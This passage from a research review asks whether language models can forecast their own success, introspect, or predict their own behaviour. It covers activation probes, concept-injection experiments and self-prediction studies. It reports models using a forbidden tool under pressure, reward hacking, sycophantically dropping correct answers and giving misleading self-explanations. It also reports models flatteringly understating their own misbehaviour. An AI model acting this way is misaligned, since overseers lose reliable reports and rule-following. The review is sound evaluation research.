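|---|---|---|
| Best probe on activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability given to the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe detected mistakes well when the model had nothing to recall, but page views did nearly as well, so an outsider who knew only how famous each subject was could have predicted most of those failures. The probe beat page views by more on mistakes driven by association, but it was too inaccurate there to rely on.

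Those mistakes looked like correct answers partly because the sorting method selected the ones in which the model relied heavily on the subject's name. But Cheang and colleagues also found a close resemblance in parts of the activations they hadn't used for sorting.

Mistakes of this kind were more common with famous subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular ones and 1% of its answers about the least popular. The engineer could have the same problem with well-known software. Her agent might recall a setting that appears in hundreds of online guides but no longer exists. Its activations could look much the same as if the memory were correct.

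### The case for private knowledge of facts

Ashuach and colleagues accept that other models usually predict a model's correctness as well as the model's own activations do. They say this is because the models tend to succeed on the same questions.

They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would be right, and compared a probe on its own activations with probes on the other models' activations. They took readings at every fifth layer, or stage of processing, and averaged the scores.

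A later version added Qwen3-32B, both as a model whose correctness is predicted and as a source of outside probes. The table uses this version. Each figure is the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe.

| Model predicted | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreement | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
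| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the full sets of factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage over probes trained on other models' activations. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other models would be correct, so Gemma may simply represent the questions better. On mathematics, no model's own probe had a reliable advantage.

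On the disagreement subsets of every factual dataset, the three smaller models' own probes beat the outside probes. Seven of the nine differences were statistically significant, and all nine were significant before Qwen3-32B was added to the comparison. The models' own probes had no such advantage on the math subsets. On GSM1K the outside probes often did better, although those subsets had only about 140 to 220 questions.

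Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is how much of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC a model's own probe closes. The advantage in AUROC is only 0.015 to 0.034.

The probes also predicted very poorly on these subsets. The published percentages imply that the three smaller models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full factual sets. On TriviaQA, Llama's own probe scored about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and it came out ahead only because the best outside probe scored about 0.49.

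We would expect this because disagreement subsets put outside probes at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage suggests that models differ internally in a relevant way, since another model's activations can mislead a probe about Llama only if they partly reflect that other model's own chances of success. So each model's activations do seem to carry more information about its own success than about another model's. We don't yet know how much adding Llama's activations would improve a good outside forecast. The two-predictor test could settle this if researchers ran it on all the questions, with and without those activations.

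### Where the advantage appears

The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew. Choosing each probe's best layer instead of averaging across layers raised the three smaller models' advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08. On MATH, the difference stayed near zero at every depth.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the advantage grows as the model retrieves facts from memory. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that information about a subject reaches the point of answering in the middle layers. However, the outside model also retrieves its own memories in its middle layers, so its activations would become more misleading on the disagreement subset at about the same depth, which could also explain the pattern.

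Another experiment tested which parts of a question produce the signal. The researchers gave models only the names and nouns from each question. Probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on factual questions, but did no better than guessing on GSM1K. Much of the factual signal therefore comes from how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question. Anyone can look up how famous these are, but a model's familiarity with the less famous ones depends partly on its training.

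### Why memory might be private and mathematics public

Two models with similar abilities can remember different obscure facts, depending on which documents their developers collected, how often each fact appeared in them, and chance differences in training. The question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" shows none of this. But if a model begins to retrieve the answer as it reads the question, its activations may show whether the retrieval is working before it writes anything.

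The difficulty of a maths problem is easier to judge from the problem itself. Any competent reader can see its length, the number of steps and the methods it needs, and these make it harder for most models. Ashuach and colleagues likewise suggest that the difficulty of reasoning depends mainly on the structure of the problem.

There may also be less to know in advance about whether a model will solve a maths problem. The model usually writes out its working, and it may fail because of a slip that hasn't happened yet when it has only read the problem. It can therefore have its own weaknesses in maths without any early sign of which attempts will fail. The lack of an advantage in these probes doesn't show that all models find the same problems hard.

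Ashuach and colleagues didn't test programming, which involves both memory and reasoning. In the dark-mode task described earlier, success depended on knowing the exact name of a Chromium setting. An agent might have private information about whether it remembers that name. But another agent may be able to judge equally well from the code whether the first agent can follow a bug through six connected files.

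### From small models to frontier systems

Researchers need a model's weights to train probes, so most of this evidence comes from small open models answering short questions. Leading commercial models are far more capable and often work on tasks that take hours.

The check with Qwen3-32B suggests that the findings aren't limited to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B's own probe did slightly worse than the best probe on a smaller model. On the disagreement subsets, its own probe had a significant advantage in two of the three datasets. Still, one model with 32 billion parameters is weak evidence about the largest systems.

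Private signals could become stronger in larger models. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, only the model with 70 billion parameters had a probe that beat the assessor on trivia. But these signals could also matter less, because a model that has memorized more facts has fewer gaps to detect, and one that can search the web can fill many of the gaps that remain. The weaker probe results for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning settings also suggest that private signals could matter less.

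Models that predict another model's performance are improving too. One frontier model can forecast another's results, and it will often know the subject better than the small models in these studies did. The results from small models show that private signals may exist and that a peer model is a demanding comparison, but the engineer can't use them to estimate how large an advantage her own agent would have in predicting itself.

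### A signal is not a report

Even if an agent's activations contain private information, the engineer sees only its output. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting which trivia questions the model would answer correctly. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Researchers built the probe from thousands of questions with known results, so it combined the model's activations and track record. In ordinary use, the model has neither those results nor any indication of which pattern in its activations goes with success. It might learn to report the signal through training.

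Some of the signal seems to affect what models say. A few models in the study sometimes replied "I don't know" even though the prompt had asked for an answer, and they did so on questions with especially low probe scores. A stated forecast can also beat a probe. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe on its activations. That probe was trained on trivia, so the model's stated confidence may have drawn on information about arithmetic that the probe was not trained to detect.

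## Can a model predict its own answers or report its own internal states?

A model might forecast its success better if it could introspect, that is, learn about its internal states without inferring them from what it has written. For example, it could notice that it doesn't remember a fact and lower its forecast. Researchers have mostly tested introspection with easier questions than whether the model will succeed, such as how it would respond to a prompt, what influenced an answer, or whether someone has altered its activations.

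### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by testing whether models can predict properties of their own answers. One task was to continue a number sequence such as "1, 4, 6". In a separate conversation, the model saw the same sequence and had to say whether its answer would be odd or even. If it would continue the sequence with 2, the right reply was "even", whether or not 2 was a sensible continuation.

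In other questions, the researchers asked the model what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about properties of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the original question. They didn't let the model write out any reasoning before replying.

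Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then asked it the same kinds of question about new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

GPT-4o could have learned this from patterns in the examples, without introspection. To check, the researchers used cross-prediction. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same number and mix of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama's.

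| Predictor | GPT-4o's answers | Llama 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

Each model predicted itself best. This advantage averaged about 15 percentage points across the two models, so GPT-4o's greater general ability can't explain it. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the weakest model in the study, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

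The trained models' predictions also partly reflected how much their answers would vary. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model would predict "a" with 70% probability. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not how often it gave different answers. Yet on a question of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between predicted and actual percentages from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3.

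Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o answered. They gave it no new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answer matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then read off the "u". A single pass through the network may be enough to produce "Fuji" but not a whole story, which would explain why the models failed on longer answers. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of their film review, the name of their story's main character or the length of their response.

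Models may predict their own one-word answers by simulating themselves. If so, their success doesn't suggest that the engineer's agent can foresee how its software repair will turn out. The agent can't produce a repair by self-simulation alone, because it may run dozens of commands, and what it does next depends on what each one returns.

### Similar models and the temperature test

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, so a close relative of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) controlled for similarity between models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and usually gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. The researchers asked 21 open models to judge sentences, and checked whether each model's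 judgments matched its own probabilities better than those of other models. They found no advantage beyond what they would expect from similarity, and a model's judgments matched the probabilities of a near-identical model about as well as its own.

The models in the grammar study weren't trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly without that training. The grammar study therefore leaves open whether training can produce privileged access.

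The temperature study mentioned earlier was a reply to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025). Comșa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgment as a modest form of introspection, because the temperature had affected the sentence, which in turn had affected the judgment.

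Song and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

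However, temperature is hard for a model to introspect on, because software applies it to the output probabilities after the network has computed them. It affects the activations only through the words it helped select. A model could fail this test and still have access to states in its activations, such as whether it is retrieving a fact. Song and colleagues don't rule out introspection in better models, and they cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access after training.

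### Explaining one's own computations

Later studies trained models on harder questions about themselves, with conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on three tasks.

In the first task, a model had to describe what activates a feature, which is a direction in the activations that responds to a particular kind of input, such as names of cities. The researchers inserted the feature into the model's input as if it were a word and trained the model to give the description. In the second, they swapped part of the activations from one sentence into another, for example from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". The model had to predict whether the swap would change its next word, and to what. In the third, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to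 a multiple-choice question, and the model had to predict what it would have answered without the hint.

*Would this change your answer?* studied a broader version of the hint task. An automated investigator searched a model's replies to real users for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 wrongly described the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The researchers trained models on thousands of such results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour.

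The table compares models that predicted or explained themselves with other models trained to predict or explain them. The last column shows the best-matched of these other models. Scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Study | Task | Model itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Describe a feature of Llama-3.1-8B (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Predict the effect of swapping Qwen3-8B's activations | 64.0% | 54.1% |
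| Li and colleagues | Predict the effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict whether Llama 70B will give in to hints or doubts | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Predict the effect of varied edits on Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | No advantage | No advantage |

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and a Llama-3.1-8B model on themselves and on each other. Llama was better than Qwen at describing Llama's features, and Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour, so it is unlikely that one of them was just the better learner.

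Similarity explains much of the feature result, because having activations in the same format helped models describe the features. The older Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter between the two models' activations. The researchers also gave every model the feature, so none had to find it in its own activations.

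The hint result is harder to dismiss because the model saw only text. But each answer was a single letter, which a model could work out internally with and without the hint. Self-simulation would be much harder in *Would this change your answer?*, where the behaviours were as varied as inventing a file name and turning a comedy into a story of psychological decline, and often appeared somewhere in a long reply.

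That account doesn't fit all the evidence. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer in response to hints or questions like "Are you sure?", even though Binder and colleagues' test of this was also narrow. *Would this change your answer?* offers two other explanations. The effects of privileged access may be fragile and depend on which models researchers compare. Or a broad task may need more than the 23,944 training examples that each predictor received, because a model has to learn its general habits before it can benefit from any private signal.

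A comparison with a stronger outside model matters more to an owner. Claude Opus 4.8 had no special training on these models, but it read the same conversations and predicted the edits' effects about as well as the models trained on themselves.

### What an explanation gives away

The swap test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares a model's explanation of its own answer with another model's. Five other models used each explanation to predict, for example, whether the original model would diagnose heart disease in a patient similar to one it had already assessed. An explanation's score was the net share of the five models' prediction errors that it removed.

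The original model's explanation helped readers more than the substitute did in all five families tested. For the GPT-5 models, it removed 35.9% of readers' errors, compared with 31.7% for the substitute. For the Gemma 3 models, it removed 35.0%, compared with 33.2%. The difference is statistically clear but small. Readers without an explanation were wrong roughly 30% of the time, so using the model's own explanation instead of the substitute led to about one extra correct prediction in every 75 to 200.

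These explanations can also mislead. About 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five readers to a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The advantage in this study may also come from something left over from answering the first question, which a model wouldn't have when forecasting its success before an attempt.

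### Reporting injected concepts

Researchers have also asked models about their activations more directly, but the answer can often be inferred from the text of the prompt. Singh and colleagues applied their text-only classifiers to two such studies, and the classifiers did about as well as the models or better. In the sentence-sorting study, shuffling the moral labels reduced the models' accuracy to nearly what they would get by always guessing the larger group.

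Concept injection avoids this problem. Lindsey (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and tested it on the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the activations that represent "dust", he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the "dust" pattern to its activations as it answered. The second prompt didn't mention dust, so nobody could have found the right answer by reading it.

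A trial counted as a success if the model's reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept, with the report coming before any mention of the concept. The last condition excluded cases where the model first wrote a word such as "dust" and then inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

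The model often failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones could make its replies incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the conditions were "kind of on hard mode", since the model had no training for the task and had to detect the injection in a single pass through the network.

Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes in general by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Another version of the prompt allowed a model that detected nothing to talk about any concept, so it could mention the injected concept without reporting an injection. The success rate was still 18%.

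### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Among usable replies at the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

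When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. They think that when a model named the right concept, the injection had simply made that word a more likely output.

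One experiment tested whether detection and correct naming depend on the same mechanism by putting the concept word into the conversation before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. If the mechanism were shared, the two should have risen by more similar amounts.

Their checks for a bias towards yes were also stricter than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen under injection was as likely to report that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but a raw detection rate overstates how often the model actually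 detects an injection.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injected concepts specifically. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual only in the trials with an injected concept, so a model could pass by detecting anything unusual. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported these trials as injections too.

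Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose whether there had been an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. The researchers conclude that the models may have only a general sensitivity to irregular input. They accept that detecting an injection requires access to something outside the text, but they dispute the claim that the models monitor their own states.

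In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. He adds that outsiders can't examine the most plausible candidates for introspection, because only the leading companies have access to their models' activations. In his view, researchers at those companies now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. Opus 4.1's result is still interesting, but nobody outside Anthropic can run the stricter controls on it.

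### From knowing an answer to knowing it is right

Binder and colleagues, like Blandfort and Pawar, note that a model can have information about what it will answer but not about whether that answer is right. This may be why Llama and GPT-4o had a large advantage in predicting their own answers, while the models in Xiao and colleagues' study had almost none in predicting their own correctness.

A model that can predict how much its answers would vary could still use that to forecast its success. On a question with one right answer, its chance of being right can't exceed the probability of its most common answer. If it would name five different cities, each 20% of the time, its chance is at most 20%, so widely varied answers are a reliable warning of failure. But consistent answers can be wrong. A model that would name the same city 95% of the time has a 95% chance of being right if that city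 is correct, and at most a 5% chance if it isn't.

Models seem to learn to predict the consistency of their answers, an imperfect signal of accuracy, more easily than accuracy itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The forecasts tracked true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects they tracked how consistent the answers were. Outside familiar subjects, a model trained this way would therefore forecast high accuracy on questions where it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

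An outsider can also measure consistency by asking the model the same question 20 times. This takes little computation for trivia but a lot for a repair that takes an hour. If the engineer's agent could estimate in a few seconds how its attempts would vary, it would have an advantage over outsiders with the same amount of computation, and so meet Song and colleagues' test for privileged access. But the failures on reviews and stories give little reason to expect this of an agent like hers. The five-cities calculation also doesn't apply directly to code, because many different repairs can be correct.

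Self-explanations would help her learn about the repair even if the agent's stated chance of success were uninformative. If the agent can report that its plan depends on one error message, for example, she can check whether it has interpreted that message correctly.

The injection results would matter for forecasting if failures came with unusual internal states, because a model that detected such a state could lower its forecast. However, researchers added a strong artificial signal in these experiments and asked the model to look for it, whereas an ordinary gap in knowledge may not register as unusual. A false but familiar memory probably wouldn't, since Cheang and colleagues found that such mistakes look much like correct answers in the activations. To show that anomaly detection helps, researchers would have to test whether a model's reports predict its failures on ordinary tasks better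 than an outside forecast does.

To turn any such signal into a forecast, a model also needs to know how good it is. If the engineer's agent noticed that it was unsure about a bug, it would need to know how often it fixes such bugs to estimate its chance of fixing this one. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. Recent models tended to underestimate themselves, and they barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and write code to test their abilities.

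## When a model describes how it will behave, is it describing itself?

An agent that can't predict how one repair will turn out might still know its general habits, such as that it does badly on database work or abandons a right answer when a user insists it is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of self-knowledge on a large scale by asking models how often they would do something and comparing the answers with what the models did.

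### Predicted and measured rates

The study covers nine evaluations. One measures exam performance, and most of the others measure misbehaviour, such as lying under pressure, discriminating between applicants or using a forbidden tool. Six of the twelve entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning and once without.

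Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are academic subjects. The model answers multiple-choice questions, and whenever it gets one right, the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of right answers that the model then gives up. In a separate conversation, the researchers describe this situation and ask the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

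Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a right answer in any subject. It actually gave them up more often in some subjects than in others, so its predictions couldn't identify the weak ones. When the researchers showed it the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the measured rates. The other models' average rate, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37.

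Like AUROC, these correlations don't depend on whether predictions are too high or too low overall. They measure only whether a model can distinguish conditions in which it does something often from those in which it does it rarely. A model that gives the same answer for every condition scores zero.

### What more information adds

The researchers gave the models increasing amounts of information. The table shows average correlations across models and evaluations.

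| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Outside analyst asked about the model | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better with more information, but outsiders with the same information did at least as well. The average measured behaviour of other models was a better predictor still, with a correlation of 0.53. The models hadn't seen those measurements, so this last comparison is uneven, but an owner who has them can use them.

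The analyst may be better at reading statistics. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.24 when they read their own records and 0.25 when they read another model's, which suggests that the records were useful, but no more so to the models they described.

Averaging raises the 0.35 figure for other models' answers, so a fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time and checks whether they match its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. When models could see the test items, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

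The researchers rewrote the description without the word "you", leaving only the test item unchanged, to make models less likely to answer the question about a typical assistant by imagining themselves. Models did about equally well whether the final question asked about themselves or about a typical assistant (0.37 and 0.38 on the development data).

They also looked at the cases in which a model's predictions for itself and for a typical assistant differed. If a model knows something about itself and predicts that it will give in to users more often than a typical assistant would, it should also give in more often than other models do. But the gap between the two predictions had almost no relation to how the model's behaviour differed from other models' (correlations of −0.03 and 0.05 for two wordings). This is stronger evidence than the similar averages, because a model that treated itself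 as typical would have no reason to make different predictions.

### Forecasting exam results

The capability evaluation is the closest of the nine to the engineer's problem. The models answered 20 questions in each of 57 subjects. Before answering each question, they read it and estimated their chance of getting it right. The researchers averaged these self-forecasts by subject.

The self-forecasts correlated at 0.43 with the models' scores, the highest that this method of asking reached on any of the nine evaluations. Forecasts for AI agents in general correlated almost as strongly, at 0.40. But the models' scores correlated more strongly with the average of other models' self-forecasts (0.62) and with other models' actual scores (0.83).

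We can learn little about private self-knowledge from these results, because only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's scores was specific to that model. By the formula given earlier, other models' scores achieved about √0.96, or 98%, of the highest correlation that noise allowed, so a model that knew all its own peculiarities could have raised the correlation only from 0.83 to about 0.85. The self-forecasts fell so far short mainly because the models misjudged which subjects are hard for AI models generally.

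The 4% figure describes average scores by subject. Two models with the same chemistry score can still miss different questions, so there may be more for a model to know about its own performance on single tasks. The engineer needs a forecast for one bug, and this evaluation can't show how much her agent could know about its performance on that bug.

The researchers did see what looked like self-knowledge during development. They asked models to predict the results of named models, including themselves, on the exact questions. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.41 when a model predicted itself and 0.21 when it predicted another model. However, a model's predictions about another model correlated better with the predictor's own results (0.28) than with the other model's. Reading a question seems to start a model working on it, so its own strengths and weaknesses influence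 its predictions about any model.

Blandfort and Pawar attribute most of the apparent self-knowledge to this effect, but on these figures it explains only about a third of the gap. The advantage nearly disappeared on the 23 subjects held back for the final test, where models' self-forecasts scored 0.43 against their own results and 0.40 against other models' results.

### Behaviour that differs between models

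A failure to find self-knowledge is more informative when models behave very differently from one another. In one evaluation, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and users press it to make booking changes that the airline's policy forbids. About 97% of the reliable variation in how often a model broke the rules was specific to that model, and other models' behaviour did not help predict it (−0.09). Each model therefore had plenty to know about itself, but self-predictions reached only 0.11, even when models saw the opening of each conversation.

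But this test was also hard, because the model saw only how the conversation began and the outcome depended on what the user said later. Weak predictions could reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange as much as a lack of self-knowledge. The final test also had only seven conditions, so each model's correlation was very imprecise. The engineer's agent also has to predict from partial information, since it sees the bug report but not the results of the commands it will run.

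The discrimination evaluation avoids the first problem. The models make yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants of different ages, sexes and races. They also predict how their approval rates for each group differ from those for 40-year-old white men. About 76% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, and the predictor saw everything relevant to each decision. Self-predictions still did no better than predictions about AI agents in general, with a correlation of 0.26 for both. A flaw in the test is a less likely explanation for the poor result here.

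Blandfort and Pawar also tested what a model's predictions added to other models' average behaviour, and one result was more favourable to self-knowledge. Predictions made with the test items in view added something (0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20), mostly on discrimination and sycophancy, but predictions from a description alone added nothing detectable (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14).

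An owner could therefore gain a little by asking the model, though perhaps only because it reads the items well. The near-zero results for the gap between a model's two answers suggest this is the better explanation.

### A flattering bias

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted lower rates on the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful. Their predictions for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. When the models were shown the test items, the difference was 9 points. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

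The bias was clearest on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool when a safe one is available. Every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. Three of the twelve entries never did, but the other nine used it about 42% of the time on average. Because the predictions were identical, they did not show which models would follow the rule.

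More explicit questions could make the denials stronger. In the reward-hacking evaluation, an exam awards the most points for an option the model believes is wrong. Given a general description, a small Gemini model predicted it would choose such options 75% of the time. When the researchers spelled out that this meant picking the wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. Casual wording and assurances that "models do this all the time" got informative answers about PropensityBench from one model, but not from the others.

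Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking models about AI agents in general, which removes much of the bias but doesn't always give a more accurate rate. When models predicted reward hacking from descriptions alone, their predictions were 2 points too low for themselves and 31 points too high for agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was about the same for both questions.

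An owner with past results can correct a steady bias, as she could with Model C. Some models rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy where they gave in most, and an owner who noticed this could reverse their rankings. She can't correct an answer that is always 0%, because it doesn't rank any case above another.

A high score is the flattering prediction for an exam. Models predicted higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 7 points when they saw a description of the exam and by 2 points when they saw the questions. Yet their predictions for themselves were 8 points too low when they saw the description and 7 points too high when they saw the questions. So the same models can underrate their general ability and overrate their chances on particular questions.

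### Leading models

Blandfort and Pawar compared the leading models with the smaller ones on the four evaluations that use only short text exchanges. When the models were given a description of the evaluation, the leading models' self-predictions were better by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When they were given the test items, the leading models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. These results don't rule out a modest advantage for the leading models, and the study didn't test the stronger successors that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 already have.

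Reasoning improved some models' predictions, but not specifically their predictions about themselves. When the test items were visible, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's correlation by 0.06 for questions about itself and by 0.26 for questions about AI agents in general. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gains were 0.19 and 0.28. The leading models' predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The leading models seem to have become better at predicting what an AI assistant would do, which is useful, but other models can also make these predictions about them.

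### Training a model on its own record

Models might lack self-knowledge because nothing in their training rewards it. The researchers therefore trained four open models on records of their own behaviour. They first measured how often each model answered "yes" to many families of questions about its preferences and opinions. They then showed the model examples from a family and trained it to state how often it answered "yes" to that family.

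The test used a tendency that varies a lot between models, the bias towards saying yes. In some questions "yes" means agreeing with a given behaviour, and in others "no" does. A model has the bias if it agrees with the behaviour more often when "yes" is the agreeing answer. On new families of questions, the correlation between the bias a model predicted and its actual bias rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma 4 and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

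Training also changed the bias that the models were learning to predict, by an average of 5 percentage points for Gemma and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama had therefore partly learned to describe its old behaviour. Retraining it on its new behaviour might change that behaviour again.

The new skill was also narrow, and did not consistently improve predictions of exam scores or sycophancy. Gemma's self-predictions on the discrimination evaluation improved by 0.41, but predictions of Gemma based on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like the other models. About 0.29 of the gain might therefore be self-knowledge. The corresponding gains for the other three models were between 0.07 and 0.14.

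Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used to teach models to predict properties of single answers. Llama's accuracy at that task rose from 46% to 74%, but its average correlation for predicting its behaviour from descriptions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

They suggest that a model's activations contain information about the answer it is about to give, and that training can teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations isn't present in the activations for any one prompt, so the model can only memorize it. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, a software repair is hard to classify, because it is a single task but its chance of success is a rate over all the ways the attempt might go.

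### When self-reports match behaviour

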